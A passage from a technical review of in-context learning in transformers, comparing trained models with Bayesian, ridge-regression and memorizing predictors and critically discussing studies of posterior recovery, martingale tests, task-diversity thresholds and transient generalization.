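Here ℓ is the prompt length and E averages over prompts. Aswadi and colleagues average over positions this way, which gives a single number but can hide a disagreement that occurs only early or late in the prompt.

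When the model outputs probabilities, researchers often use the symmetrized Kullback–Leibler divergence,

½ [ KL(p ‖ q) + KL(q ‖ p) ]

where p is the model's distribution for the next token and q is the reference's. KL(p ‖ q) and KL(q ‖ p) generally differ, so averaging them avoids having to choose a direction. For the two coin predictors, the symmetrized divergence is 0.0004 after one head and 0.012 after five, about thirty times as large.

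Wurgaft and colleagues combine three distances into a *relative distance*. Let h be the model, G the generalizing predictor and M the memorizing predictor. Then

r = [ d(h, G) − d(h, M) ] / d(G, M),  d_rel = (r + 1)/2

The distance d is either the ordinary distance between predictions or the symmetrized divergence. The score is 0 when the model's predictions match those of the generalizing predictor and 1 when they match those of the memorizing predictor. Wurgaft and colleagues used this score to map how models move between the two predictors as the number of training tasks and the length of training change.

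The score can be misleading when the model matches neither reference. On the one-example prompt x = 1, y = −1, ridge regression predicts −0.8 for the query 1, and the memorizing predictor with the list {−1, 0.5} predicts −0.98. Suppose the model takes a gradient step of size 0.5 and predicts −0.5. Its prediction is 0.30 from ridge regression's and 0.48 from the memorizing predictor's, and the two references are 0.18 apart. So r = −1 and the relative distance is 0, the same score as for a perfect match with ridge regression. The absolute distances, which Wurgaft and colleagues also report, would show that the model matches neither reference. The score also becomes unstable when the two references nearly agree, because it divides by the distance between them.

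### Prompts on which the candidates disagree

The same gradient step and memorizing predictor make nearly equal predictions when the example has one label and very different predictions when it has others. The table shows their predictions for the query x = 1 after a single example with x = 1.

| Label y | Gradient step of size 0.5 | Memorizing predictor, list {−1, 0.5} | Squared difference |
|---|---|---|---|
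| −1 | −0.5 | −0.98 | 0.23 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.23 | 0.05 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.499 | 0.0000007 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.25 |

A researcher who tested only y = 1 could not tell the two candidates apart, even if the model's output matched them very precisely. The squared difference between the candidates' predictions averages about 0.11 over all the labels that the two listed tasks would produce at x = 1, so a model within 0.001 of one candidate would clearly not match the other.

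Researchers should therefore choose test prompts where the candidates disagree. They can find these before testing the model by running the candidates on many prompts and keeping those where the predictions differ most. The prompts should still be ones that training could have produced, because the optimality proof covers only those.

A model that outputs a whole distribution over labels can also reveal differences that point predictions miss. At y ≈ 0.61, ridge regression and the memorizing predictor make nearly the same point prediction, but the variance of the predicted label is 0.45 under the Gaussian prior and only about 0.26 under the list, because the example has nearly ruled out the weight −1.

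### The same prediction from different posteriors

Changing the label does not always make the candidates' predictions differ. In the two-weight example of Aswadi and colleagues, the Gaussian and the spike-and-slab prior both lead to a prediction of 0. The input (1, 1) gives information only about the sum of the weights, while the query (1, −1) depends on their difference, so any prior that treats the two weights alike leads to a prediction of 0 whatever the label.

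The predicted distributions do differ. When the label is 1, the Gaussian prior gives a single peak at 0, while the spike-and-slab prior gives one peak near 1 and another near −1.

For coins and urns, even comparing full next-token distributions can fail to distinguish two predictors, because these distributions depend only on the posterior mean. After ten heads and ten tails, the predictor with two listed coins gives them equal posterior weight and gives heads a probability of 0.5. The predictor with a uniform prior has a posterior concentrated around a fair coin, but it also gives heads 0.5, so the symmetrized divergence between the two next-token distributions is zero. The predictors differ on the probability that the next two tosses are both heads, which is 0.34 under the list and 0.26 under the uniform prior.

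The model's next-flip predictions after every possible sequence would identify the prior, because they determine the probability of every longer sequence. Researchers can test only some sequences, so Aswadi and colleagues recover the posterior more directly, using the model's own continuations.

### Predictive Monte Carlo

Their method, *predictive Monte Carlo*, comes from Bayesian statistics and needs only the model's next-token probabilities:

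1. Give the model a prompt and draw the next token from its predicted distribution.
2. Add that token to the prompt and repeat for N steps.
3. Estimate the task from the completed sequence. For a coin, this is the fraction of heads.
4. Start again from the original prompt, R times in all. The R estimates approximate the posterior that the model implicitly uses. With an empty prompt, they approximate its prior.

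This works because a predictor that is uncertain about the task produces continuations that differ from one another. After ten heads and ten tails, the predictor with two listed coins generates a head as the next flip half the time. A head makes the 80% coin more likely, which makes further heads more likely. Each continuation eventually settles near 20% or 80% heads. Continuations from the uniform prior mostly end up between 30% and 70%. By de Finetti's theorem, the long-run frequency of heads in such a sequence has exactly the same distribution as the hidden task.

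Aswadi and colleagues first tried this on a transformer they had trained on coins with uniformly random biases. For a prompt with 5 ones and 27 zeros, they drew 1,000 continuations of 450 flips. The estimates closely followed the exact posterior, which has a mean of 0.18 and a standard deviation of 0.06. They then trained two-layer transformers on finite lists of tasks from three families.

| Training tasks | How they estimated the task | Continuations per prompt | Recovered posterior |
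|---|---|---|---|
| 8 urns with 12 colors | Color frequencies | 100, of 239 draws each | Close to the memorizing posterior, also for a new urn |
| 8 regression tasks with 8 weights | Least squares | 100, of 56 examples each | Close to the memorizing posterior for a training task, but to neither reference for a new task |
| 4 Markov chains with 10 states | Smoothed transition counts | 128, of 400 tokens each | Close to the memorizing posterior, but less so than in the other families |

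In all three families, the continuations of an empty prompt recovered the list of training tasks. To draw labels for regression, Aswadi and colleagues had to replace the model's usual single output with probabilities for 256 intervals. They drew the inputs themselves because the model predicts only labels.

To compare two posteriors, they use the squared *energy distance*,

2E‖U − V‖ − E‖U − U′‖ − E‖V − V′‖

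where U and U′ are independent draws from one posterior and V and V′ from the other. It is zero only if the posteriors are identical. For the two coin predictors after ten heads and ten tails, it is about 0.18, although their next-flip predictions are the same. The urn models gave a practical case. As the number of training urns grew, the recovered posterior moved from the memorizing to the generalizing one, but the symmetrized divergence on prompts of 16 draws did not show this change. Aswadi and colleagues attribute this to the short prompts, because early in a sequence the model's predictions stayed closer to the memorizing predictor's.

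The method assumes that the model's own continuations have the same probability in every order. For Markov chains, a weaker condition is enough, but every state must keep recurring. An ideal model would meet these conditions, but a trained one only approximates them, and Aswadi and colleagues did not verify them. Where the recovered posterior matched a known one, the match is good evidence that the method worked. For the new regression task, they could not tell whether the model used some other posterior or the method had failed.

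Continuations also have to be long enough to estimate probabilities precisely. Those for the Markov chains contain only about 40 visits to each state, so an estimated transition probability near 0.1 has a random error of roughly 0.04. This error probably contributes to the looser match, which Aswadi and colleagues attribute to the 90 free numbers in each transition table and the small size of the model.

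Outside artificial data, the inputs become a problem. Fortini, Petrone and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty Decomposition for Bayes-Filtered Transformers via Bayesian Predictive Inference*, point out that these models don't predict future inputs, so someone has to simulate them. They avoid continuations altogether by using the size of the model's past updates. If gₖ is the predicted probability of heads after k flips, they approximate the posterior for the coin's bias after n flips by a Gaussian with mean gₙ and variance Vₙ/n, where

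Vₙ = (1/n) Σₖ k² (gₖ − gₖ₋₁)²

The exact coin formula shows why this approximation is reasonable. Flip k changes the forecast by (yₖ − gₖ₋₁)/(k + a + b), where yₖ is 1 for heads and 0 for tails, and a and b are the pseudo-counts. Multiplying this change by k roughly cancels the denominator, so Vₙ is close to the average of (yₖ − gₖ₋₁)². For a coin with bias θ, this average approaches θ(1 − θ), and θ(1 − θ)/n is the posterior variance in a long prompt. On a trained coin model, the approximation was close to the exact posterior after 200 flips.

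### The martingale condition

A Bayesian forecaster can't expect its own forecast to rise or fall. If it expected new data to raise the probability on average, it should have raised it already. A sequence of forecasts with this property is a *martingale*:

E[ Pₙ₊₁(A) | first n observations ] = Pₙ(A)

Here Pₙ(A) is the probability, after n observations, that the next one falls in the set A, and the average is over the forecaster's own predictions for observation n + 1.

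With a uniform prior, the probability of heads after one head is 2/3. If the next flip is a head, which has probability 2/3, the forecast rises to 3/4. Otherwise it falls to 1/2. The expected next forecast is (2/3)(3/4) + (1/3)(1/2) = 2/3, the same as the current one. If a model gave 0.9 instead of 3/4 after two heads, the expected next forecast would be 0.77, above the current 2/3, so no prior on coins could produce its forecasts.

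A model can pass the test without being Bayesian in the required sense. Suppose its forecast starts at 0.5 and, after each flip, moves one tenth of the way toward 1 for heads or toward 0 for tails. The expected move is always zero, so the forecasts are a martingale. But the forecast is 0.495 after a head followed by a tail and 0.505 after a tail followed by a head, whereas a Bayes predictor for coin flips would ignore the order. The test also doesn't check for the right prior, since a model that always predicts 0.5 passes it.

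Fortini and colleagues list progressively weaker conditions, starting with order-independence and then the martingale condition. Their own condition is weaker still and allows systematic drifts in the forecast if they eventually cancel. Their checks on the small coin model were consistent with this condition.

Whether the test applies also depends on the data. In a Markov chain that mostly alternates between A and B, a correct forecaster expects the probability of B to fall right after a B. Its next-token forecast is therefore not a martingale, although its estimated transition table is.

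### Testing for posterior sampling

In a *bandit* problem, a player repeatedly chooses between several options, called arms, whose average rewards are unknown. *Thompson sampling* draws one possible task from the posterior and plays the best arm for that task, so it plays each arm with the posterior probability that it is best. The Decision-Pretrained Transformer (DPT) learns to predict the best arm from past arms and rewards. With ideal training, its output would equal the Thompson probabilities. Chen, Du and colleagues (2026) tested whether this holds for small trained models, with four layers and vectors of 32 numbers, in *Is In-Context Reinforcement Learning a Posterior Sampler?*

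**Equivalent prompts.** If rewards have Gaussian noise of known variance, the posterior depends only on how often each arm was played and on its total reward. Rewards of 0.2 and 0.6 from an arm are therefore equivalent to 0.6 and 0.2, or to 0.3 and 0.5. Chen and colleagues changed prompts while preserving these totals, either by sorting the examples by reward or by replacing each arm's rewards with random numbers that have the same average. Over 5,000 prompts, they tested whether the change shifted the average probability DPT gave to any arm. They found a shift in all 56 combinations of bandit type, prompt length and kind of change, with p-values (the probability of a shift at least this large by chance) ranging from 0.0002 to less than 10⁻³⁰⁰.

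Such p-values show that a shift exists but don't measure its size. With five arms and 5,000 prompts, an average shift of about 0.04 standard deviations is enough for a model to fail the test. The failures may also partly reflect unfamiliar prompts, because the changed prompts are unlike the training data. In a random sequence, 500 rewards almost never arrive in ascending order, and the replacement noise, before centering, had nearly twice the standard deviation of real rewards. Randomly reordering the rewards would have produced more natural prompts, but the average shift would then be zero by symmetry, even for a model that is sensitive to order.

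**Martingale tests.** The probability of each arm should also be a martingale when the model generates its own future. DPT doesn't predict rewards, so Chen and colleagues built two variants that do. DPT′ learns to predict the best arm together with its reward, and GDPT learns to predict the next arm and reward in records of Thompson sampling. They generated 5,000 continuations from each starting prompt.

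DPT′ failed every martingale test, but a perfectly trained DPT′ would fail too. Suppose arm 2 always pays 0.5, and arm 1 either always pays 1 or always pays 0, with equal probability. Arm 1 is then best with probability 0.5. Half the time, DPT′ generates arm 1 and a reward of 1, because arm 1 pays 1 whenever it is the best arm. This raises the probability that arm 1 is best to 1. Otherwise, DPT′ generates arm 2 and a reward of 0.5, which leaves the probability at 0.5. The average is 0.75, so the forecast drifts upward even with perfect training. The continuations are draws from the forecast for the best arm, although Chen and colleagues treat them as draws from the model's posterior predictive distribution.

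GDPT doesn't have this problem, and it failed 78 of 80 tests. The two exceptions had rewards of 0 or 1, with p-values of 0.099 and 0.094. In the Gaussian problems, the average rewards were drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, so if the Thompson sampler that GDPT imitated used the usual Gaussian prior, even a perfect copy would violate the condition slightly. The problems with rewards of 0 or 1 avoid this complication because the standard sampler can represent their uniform prior exactly. On these problems, every p-value was below 10⁻²³ when the starting prompts came from GDPT's own play and contained at least 200 examples.

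GDPT is therefore not an exact posterior sampler, though its rewards in the Gaussian problems closely followed those of Thompson sampling. Sensitivity to order does not fully explain the failures. When Chen and colleagues rebuilt DPT for Gaussian rewards to ignore order completely, it still responded to the replaced rewards.

### Predicting whole distributions

Most constructions for transformers produce a single number. Kang, Lee and Cheng (2026), in *Transformers Can Learn Posterior Predictive Distributions In-Context*, constructed weights that produce a distribution for *Gaussian process regression*. This method puts a prior directly on functions, and a kernel κ(x, x′) gives the prior covariance between their values at two inputs. Let G be the table of kernel values between the examples, k the list of kernel values between the examples and the query, and σ² the noise variance. The predicted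 label then has a Gaussian distribution with

mean μ = kᵀ(G + σ²I)⁻¹y  
variance τ = κ(x, x) + σ² − kᵀ(G + σ²I)⁻¹k

If κ is the product of the two inputs, this gives the same prediction as ridge regression, along with a variance. For the prompt x = 1, y = 1 with σ² = 0.25, the prediction at x = 1 has a mean of 0.8 and a variance of 0.45.

Both formulas contain the same inverse, applied once to the labels y and once to k. In the construction, attention solves both systems at the same time with an iteration much like gradient descent, one step per layer. A feed-forward block then turns μ and τ into probabilities for C intervals of possible labels. This is simple because the logarithm of a Gaussian density at a point t is μt/τ − t²/2τ plus a constant, and the softmax removes the constant. Kang and colleagues prove that the total variation distance, the largest difference in the probability that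 two distributions give to any event, is at most proportional to

e^(−(1−ρ)L) + δ + 1/C + ε

Here L is the number of layers, ρ < 1 depends on the examples, δ is the error of the feed-forward block, and ε is the probability that a label falls outside the range of the intervals.

The trained models had 2 to 32 layers and 16 to 256 intervals, and their error fell as either number grew. Dividing the attention weights by their sum, as softmax does, was essential for prompts of lengths not seen in training. The largest eigenvalue of G grows in proportion to the number of examples, so without the division, a step size that works for 128 examples can cause divergence with many more. With the division, the largest safe step no longer depends on prompt length. Models with 32 layers were trained on prompts of 64 to 128 examples and tested on prompts of 40 to 200. Outside the training range, their error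 stayed stable with the division but rose sharply without it.

The trained models kept most of the construction's structure, including which matrix entries had to be zero. The experiments show that training can find good values within that structure. They do not show that an unrestricted transformer would learn the same algorithm, and Kang and colleagues do not claim that it would.

### Likelihood-ratio tests

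Classification offers another exact reference. If the distributions of two classes are known, the best classifier compares how probable the query is under each and uses the logarithm of their ratio. Chaudhry and Gadkari (2026), in *Implicit Statistical Inference in Transformers*, trained two-layer transformers on prompts with 32 labeled points in 16 dimensions, using two kinds of task:

- **Different means.** The classes are centered at k + μ and k − μ, where μ is a random direction of length one and k a random shift. The log-likelihood ratio is 2μ·(x − k).
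- **Different spreads.** Both classes are centered at zero but have different standard deviations, between 0.5 and 3. The ratio depends only on the length of x.

They compared the models with an oracle that knows the true parameters.

| Task | Model's accuracy | Oracle's accuracy | Linear correlation with the true log ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Different means | 78.3% | 84.6% | 0.86 |
| Different spreads | 83.0% | 84.0% | 0.60 |

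For different spreads, the rank correlation was 0.98, so the model ordered the queries almost perfectly, but it compressed the scale. The compression hurts its performance very little, because the true log ratio can exceed 200 and a classifier that is already nearly certain gains almost nothing from more certainty.

Chaudhry and Gadkari take the 6.3-point gap for different means as a sign that the model only approximates the optimal rule, but the oracle is the wrong reference because no predictor can learn μ and k exactly from 32 points. The natural estimate of μ is half the difference between the two class averages. With about 16 points per class, each of its 16 coordinates has an error variance of about 1/32, so the cosine of the angle between the estimated and true directions averages about 0.82. With the error in k included, the expected accuracy is about 79%. By symmetry, the Bayes predictor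 uses essentially the same rule, so the model was within about a point of the best possible accuracy. In the other task, the same 32 points provide about 256 numbers for estimating each standard deviation, so the oracle has hardly any advantage there.

The model also depended on the labels, since its accuracy fell to chance when Chaudhry and Gadkari shuffled them within the prompts. Removing positional information made no difference. The model's outputs correlated only weakly (0.33) with those of a kernel smoother that weights labels by the raw inner products of the inputs. This rules out that smoother, but not one with a learned measure of similarity.

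The model departed more clearly from the Bayes predictor when they tripled the typical size of the shift k at test. Accuracy fell to 65% and the correlation with the true log ratio fell to 0.57. The Bayes predictor for the training tasks would have done almost as well as before, because it estimates the shift from the examples.

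## Varying the number of training tasks and the length of training

Raventós and colleagues trained transformers on fixed lists of up to 2²⁰ (about a million) tasks. Each prompt used a task from the list with new inputs and new noise, so a model could train on the same task thousands of times without seeing the same prompt twice. The memorizing predictor has the lowest possible loss on such data, however long the list is. The experiment tested whether the trained model would behave like that predictor.

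### The task diversity threshold

Each task was a linear regression with eight weights, and each prompt had 16 examples with a noise variance of 0.25. The main model had eight layers, two attention heads per layer and vectors of 128 numbers. It trained for 500,000 steps of 256 prompts, for a total of 128 million prompts. Raventós and colleagues compared it with ridge regression and the memorizing predictor, both on the training tasks and on new tasks from the same Gaussian distribution.

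With up to about 64 training tasks, the model performed like the memorizing predictor, nearly optimally on those tasks and poorly on new ones. With more training tasks, its error on new tasks approached that of ridge regression, and it did so with far fewer training tasks than the memorizing predictor needed. The improvement was gradual, and a single curve of error against the number of training tasks shows no obvious threshold.

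The threshold appeared when the models were trained on more data without more tasks. Doubling or quadrupling the number of prompts per step made each task come up two or four times as often. For lists of up to 2¹⁴ (16,384) tasks, this helped the model memorize its list, as one would expect. From 2¹⁵ (32,768) tasks on, it moved the model's predictions closer to ridge regression, on both listed and new tasks. Doubling the number of steps instead of the batch size put the crossover at the same number of tasks.

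They also tested new tasks that lay between two training tasks. At the midpoint, the model trained on 2⁵ tasks did as badly as the memorizing predictor. With 2¹⁰ training tasks it did better but fell short of ridge regression, and with 2¹⁵ it matched ridge regression.

### Why the result is puzzling

Above the threshold, the model ends up with ridge regression, even though the memorizing predictor would have a lower loss on the listed tasks, which are the only ones used in training. The two predictors still differ widely with 32,768 tasks in eight dimensions. The nearest listed vector to a typical new task is about 0.95 away, so the memorizing predictor's squared error on new tasks stays near 0.9 even in a very long prompt. Ridge regression's error falls to about 0.3 after 15 examples (leaving out the label noise). On a listed task, 15 examples are enough to identify the right vector almost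 every time, so the memorizing predictor's error is close to zero, while ridge regression's is still 0.3.

The simplest explanation is that training stopped too early. To check this, Raventós and colleagues trained a smaller model, with four layers and vectors of 64 numbers, for up to two million steps of 512 prompts each. Its threshold was lower, between 2¹¹ and 2¹² tasks, and did not change when they trained for four times as long. Below the threshold, the model approached ridge regression until some step t* and then moved away from it. Up to 2¹⁰ tasks, t* grew roughly as the number of tasks to the power 0.47. Above the threshold, the distance to ridge regression fell until the end of training, well past the step where this power law predicts it would start to rise.

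Another possibility is that the model memorizes the training tasks imprecisely. To test this, Raventós and colleagues replaced each point in the memorizing predictor's prior with a small Gaussian, choosing the width that worked best on new tasks. With 2¹³ or more training tasks, the transformer still did better on new tasks than this blurred predictor.

Raventós and colleagues also averaged the weights of small models trained on finite lists of tasks with those of models that got a fresh task for every prompt. If the averaged model has a much higher loss than the two originals, the originals lie in separate valleys of the loss landscape. This happened with short lists, but with about 2¹³ tasks or more, averaging barely raised the loss. Models trained on long lists therefore seem to find much the same solution as models with unlimited tasks. They suspect that some implicit regularization in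 training is responsible, but do not identify it.

### What moves the threshold

*Weight decay* shrinks a network's weights a little at every training step. Increasing it over three orders of magnitude consistently lowered the threshold, but above the threshold, models with more weight decay were further from ridge regression.

In the small model, adding layers or lengthening the vectors raised the threshold, as expected if larger networks can memorize more tasks. The main model has about eight times as many weights in its layers as the small one, and its threshold is about eight times as high. But storage capacity alone can't explain the threshold, because lengthening the main model's vectors had no visible effect on it.

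The experiments on dimension used a 12-layer model and increased the prompt length and the noise along with the number of weights. The threshold was roughly 2¹⁴ tasks for 8 weights, 2¹⁵ for 16 and 2¹⁶ for 32, or about 2,000 tasks per weight in each case. To match ridge regression on new tasks, the memorizing predictor would need a list of tasks that grows exponentially with the dimension, because the list has to cover the whole space. At 2²⁰ tasks, the transformer stayed close to ridge regression in every dimension tested, while the memorizing predictor moved further from it as the dimension grew.

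The threshold was still between 2¹⁴ and 2¹⁵ tasks when Raventós and colleagues drew the weights from a Laplace distribution, which has a sharper peak and heavier tails than a Gaussian. Ridge regression is not optimal for these tasks, so they used a transformer trained on unlimited Laplace tasks as the reference instead.

### Theory for one layer of linear attention

The linear growth with dimension also appears in theory. Lu, Letey and colleagues (2025), in *Asymptotic theory of in-context learning by linear attention*, calculated the errors of a single linear-attention layer trained on k tasks with d weights each. They let d go to infinity while k and the prompt length ℓ grew in proportion to d, and the number of training prompts n grew in proportion to d². Some steps of the derivation are not rigorous, but simulations agree with the results.

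They measured how much worse the layer does on new tasks than on its training tasks. When ℓ/d and n/d² are both very large, this gap is

(1 − k/d) · (1 + cρ/(1 + ρ))  if k < d,  and 0 if k > d

where ρ is the noise variance and c = n/(dℓ). The transition therefore comes at one task per weight.

The noiseless case shows why. The layer essentially multiplies Xᵀy by one fixed matrix, and its squared error is quadratic in w, so the training tasks affect training only through their average wwᵀ. Fewer than d tasks can't span the space, and training doesn't determine how the matrix should act in the directions they miss. With two tasks in four dimensions, half of a new task's variance lies in those directions, and the gap is ½. Once the tasks span the whole space and the prompts are long enough, the matrix works for every w.

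This layer never memorizes the way the models in the larger experiment do, because one fixed matrix can't hold a list of vectors and compare their likelihoods. Its transition depends instead on how well the training tasks cover the possible directions. This also explains how the theoretical threshold for eight weights can be eight tasks, when Raventós and colleagues found more than 16,000. The definitions differ too, since the theoretical threshold concerns a gap in performance and theirs concerns the effect of additional data. Lu and colleagues tested their prediction on small networks with softmax attention and feed-forward blocks, in 20, 40 and 80 dimensions, and found that the gap closed at slightly fewer than d tasks.

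Because the researchers trained on a fixed set of prompts, the error on new tasks peaks when the number of prompts, n, is about d², the number of weights to fit, and then falls again. They do not expect this peak when every training prompt is new.

Wu, Zou and colleagues (2023), in *How Many Pretraining Tasks Are Needed for In-Context Learning of Linear Regression?*, studied the same kind of layer in the form of one preconditioned gradient step. Each of their T tasks supplies a single training prompt. They prove that the layer's error exceeds the best a single step can achieve by at most a term that shrinks exponentially during training, plus one proportional to

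D log T / T

Here D is an effective dimension. It is at most d², which it reaches when the inputs vary equally in all directions and T is large. If most of the variance lies in a few directions, D can be far smaller, and the number of tasks needed may hardly depend on d.

In the worst case, this bound requires about d² tasks, while Lu and colleagues need only about d. The two results are consistent because the bound assumes a new task for every prompt, so the number of tasks equals the number of prompts. When tasks can repeat, d² prompts can share roughly d tasks.

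Wu and colleagues also prove that the trained layer's error matches that of ridge regression up to a constant factor, provided that test prompts are about as long as training prompts. They assume that the noise variance is at least comparable to the variance of the noiseless labels. The experiment of Raventós and colleagues doesn't meet this assumption, because its noise variance is 0.25 and its noiseless labels have a variance of 8. With 15 examples, the best single step has an error of about 3 in that experiment, ten times that of ridge regression. The proof also covers only tasks that appear once, so it gives a reason why training might need few tasks but can't explain why a deep model shown the same tasks thousands of times fails to memorize them.

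### Generalization that disappears during training

Below the threshold, the predictions of Raventós and colleagues' small models first moved toward those of ridge regression and then away from them. This *transient generalization* also occurs outside regression. For *The Transient Nature of Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers* (2023), Singh, Chan and colleagues designed classification data that a model can label correctly either by using the labeled examples in the prompt or by remembering from training which label belongs to each item (in-weights learning). Across a range of model sizes and datasets, the models first learned to use the prompt and later lost this ability, while the training loss kept falling. Long training is a common way to get good performance out of a small, cheap model, so Singh and colleagues ask how long developers should train such models.

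The change would not have shown up in a loss curve, because a model that remembers the labels also answers the training prompts correctly. Telling the two strategies apart requires testing the model on new items or on prompts that don't contain the answer.

Carroll, Hoogland and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers*, studied the effect in regression with an intermediate number of tasks. They used principal component analysis to place the training paths of several models in one low-dimensional picture, which shows the models heading toward ridge regression before they specialize. Their explanation is a changing balance between loss and complexity. In the Bayesian theory they draw on, the log posterior probability of a solution after n samples is approximately

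−nL − λ log n

where L is the solution's average loss and λ its complexity. The first term grows faster than the second, so a simple solution can win early and a more accurate one later. If the complex solution has a loss lower by 0.001 and a λ higher by 50, for example, it takes over after about 670,000 samples.

Carroll and colleagues tested the explanation by estimating λ for their transformers with the *local learning coefficient*, which roughly measures how many effective parameters a solution uses. The theory describes Bayesian sampling of network weights rather than ordinary training, so it applies here as an analogy and needs such measurements to support it.

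### A weighted average of two predictors

Wurgaft and colleagues turned the idea into a formula for the predictions of a transformer after N training steps on D tasks. They treat its output as an average of the memorizing predictor M and the generalizing predictor G:

h = σ(η) M + (1 − σ(η)) G,  σ(η) = 1/(1 + e^(−η))

The weight depends on η, the log odds of M against G:

η = γ N^(1−α) ΔL − log 2 · (K_M^β − K_G^β)

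ΔL is the average loss of G minus that of M on the training tasks, and K_M and K_G are the complexities of the two predictors. The formula applies Bayes' rule to the choice of predictor. The first term is the evidence from training. For a perfect Bayesian learner, this evidence would grow in proportion to N, but the loss of neural networks typically falls as a power of the amount of training, so the formula uses N^(1−α) instead. The second term comes from a prior that gives a predictor of complexity K a probability proportional to 2^(−K^β).

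Suppose α = 0.5, γΔL = 0.05 and the complexity term is 10. Then η = 0.05√N − 10, and the weight on the memorizing predictor is:

| Training steps | η | Weight on the memorizing predictor |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | −5 | 0.007 |
| 40,000 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 90,000 | 5 | 0.993 |

The model generalizes at first and later memorizes. With more tasks, the memorizing predictor is more complex and its advantage in loss, ΔL, is smaller. If the complexity term doubles and ΔL halves, the crossover moves from 40,000 steps to 640,000. In an experiment of 100,000 steps, the model would then still be generalizing when training ended. The formula can therefore account for both transient generalization and an apparent threshold in the number of tasks.

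Wurgaft and colleagues tested it on urns, regression and a classification task in which a model can copy a label from the prompt or remember it. Each test used 11 lists, from 4 to 4,096 tasks, and many points during training. They fitted α, β and γ to 80% of the combinations of D and N and kept the rest for checking. They repeated this for 72 combinations of setting, network width, prompt length and task dimension. The average results were:

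| Setting | Agreement with the transformer's predictions | Correlation of σ(η) with the relative distance |
|---|---|---|
| Urns | Rank correlation 0.97 | 0.99 |
| Linear regression | R² = 0.97 | 0.99 |
| Classification | Agreement 0.92 | 0.98 |

This is a close fit for three parameters, and leaving any of them out made it worse. Fitting a separate weight for every combination of D and N instead would need more than 900 numbers for many of these grids. The fitted β fell as the feed-forward blocks became wider, meaning that wider networks had a smaller penalty for complexity and memorized more. The urn models had a single layer and never formed an *induction head*, a circuit that finds earlier occurrences of the current token and reads what followed them. Generalization was transient in those models too, so the loss of induction heads can't be the general explanation for this transience.

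Setting η to zero gives the time until memorization:

N* = [ log 2 · (K_M^β − K_G^β) / (γΔL) ]^(1/(1−α))

The predicted time to crossover grows faster than the number of tasks. To test this, Wurgaft and colleagues trained on 256 urns for two million steps and on 512 urns for ten million, lowering the learning rate over time. The predictions were good for smaller numbers of urns, but the last two crossovers came later than predicted.

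### How much the fit establishes

The held-out points come from the same grids as the fitted ones, so most of the test is interpolation. Wurgaft and colleagues also leave out the start of training, when neither predictor describes the model. Over much of a typical grid, the model is clearly close to one predictor or the other, which makes high correlations easier to get. Predicting the time until memorization is a harder test because it requires extrapolation, and the formula began to fail on it.

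The measure of complexity is the weakest part of this analysis. The true measure would be Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces a predictor, but no algorithm can compute it. Wurgaft and colleagues instead compressed each predictor's Python code, along with any stored numbers it needs, using four different programs, and took the smallest file size. Only the memorizing predictor's file grows with each added task, because it contains the whole task list. Random numbers hardly compress, so the size also depends on how many digits the file stores for each one, and a transformer may need far fewer digits.

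File size can also be a poor measure of how hard a predictor is for a transformer. The measurements leave out PyTorch, the software library that both predictors use. Code for ridge regression can invert a matrix with a single PyTorch call, whereas a transformer seems to need many layers to get the same result. In three classification tests with 16-dimensional items, the two files were about the same size for short lists, although the transformers clearly tended to memorize. Wurgaft and colleagues multiplied the size of the generalizing predictor's code by five in those tests, which restored a good fit. They disclose this change and call the assumed link between program length and difficulty for a transformer a crucial limitation. But if the complexity estimate can be multiplied by five to fit the results, the formula explains those cases only after the fact.

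The evidence term has a similar problem. In the derivation, γ contains the predictor's loss, which differs between M and G and changes with the number of tasks, but the fit uses one γ for a whole grid. The safest conclusion is that the data support a general trade-off in which the penalty for memorizing rises with the number of tasks and the benefit accumulates with training. The fit is much weaker evidence about what that penalty consists of.

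### Whether generalization lasts

Raventós and colleagues think the models' behavior really changes at the threshold. Above it, their models kept getting closer to ridge regression in the longest runs, and more data also brought them closer. Wurgaft and colleagues disagree that this would continue indefinitely. They think a model above the threshold is moving toward the memorizing predictor, but so slowly that the experiment ends before it gets there.

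For their rebuttal, they trained on 256 and 512 regression tasks for 100,000 steps. The model got closer to both predictors, but it approached the memorizing one faster, so its relative distance rose. For example, suppose the two predictors are 0.25 apart. A model starts 0.30 from ridge regression and 0.50 from the memorizing predictor, and ends 0.15 and 0.30 away. Its relative distance rises from 0.1 to 0.2, even though its distance from ridge regression has halved.

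The two groups' measurements are therefore compatible. As expected, the model approaches the memorizing predictor on training tasks. The equation in the optimality proof shows that the excess training loss equals the average squared distance from that predictor, so any model whose expected training loss is still falling must be getting closer to it. A model above the threshold reported by Raventós and colleagues would contradict their result if it eventually moved away from ridge regression, but this experiment didn't show such a model.

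The two groups also mean different things by "above the threshold". The small model of Raventós and colleagues had a threshold of around 3,000 tasks. With 256 or 512 tasks, they would expect the model to approach ridge regression and later move away from it, and 100,000 steps may have been too few for the second change to appear. The rebuttal used 12.8 million prompts, compared with about a billion in the longest runs by Raventós and colleagues. It also used less noisy labels and prompts twice as long, which could shift the threshold.

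The learning rate in the long runs fell to zero by the end, so a model that had not yet turned away had less and less chance to do so. The break in the power law for t* is also weaker evidence than it looks, because it suggests a change at the threshold only if t* would otherwise have kept following that law. In the formula of Wurgaft and colleagues, the crossover time grows faster and faster as tasks are added. If t* does the same, a run of any fixed length will seem to show a sudden break.

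For any finite list, the memorizing predictor has a slightly lower loss, so the formula gives a finite time until memorization. That time can be extremely long when the two predictors nearly agree, and Wurgaft and colleagues accept that generalization would then persist in practice. In their experiments, however, some models trained with a constant learning rate stopped moving toward the memorizing predictor well before they reached it, which contradicts the formula. Lowering the learning rate during training sometimes fixed this, but in regression it worked with 500 warm-up steps and failed with 5,000.

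I think the evidence proves neither that generalization is permanent nor that memorization is inevitable. A long run above the small model's threshold, with a learning rate that stays high enough for the model to keep changing, would be more informative than another fit to short runs.

### The dispute over "non-Bayesian" learning

Raventós and colleagues argue that their models can solve new tasks only because they depart from the best predictor for the training data. They chose the term "non-Bayesian" in response to the theory that a language model learns a prior over the tasks in its training data, and a prompt only helps it find the relevant one. If this theory fully explained in-context learning, a model trained on 32,768 regression vectors should keep answering new tasks with mixtures of those vectors.

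Wurgaft and colleagues reply that one should ask under what assumptions the learning is Bayesian. Their account has one prior over tasks, which applies within a prompt, and another over predictors, which applies during training. A learner that strongly favors simple predictors may rationally choose ridge regression even when the memorizing predictor has a lower training loss. They cautiously conclude that in-context learning is approximately Bayesian, given a bias toward simplicity and an inefficient use of training data.

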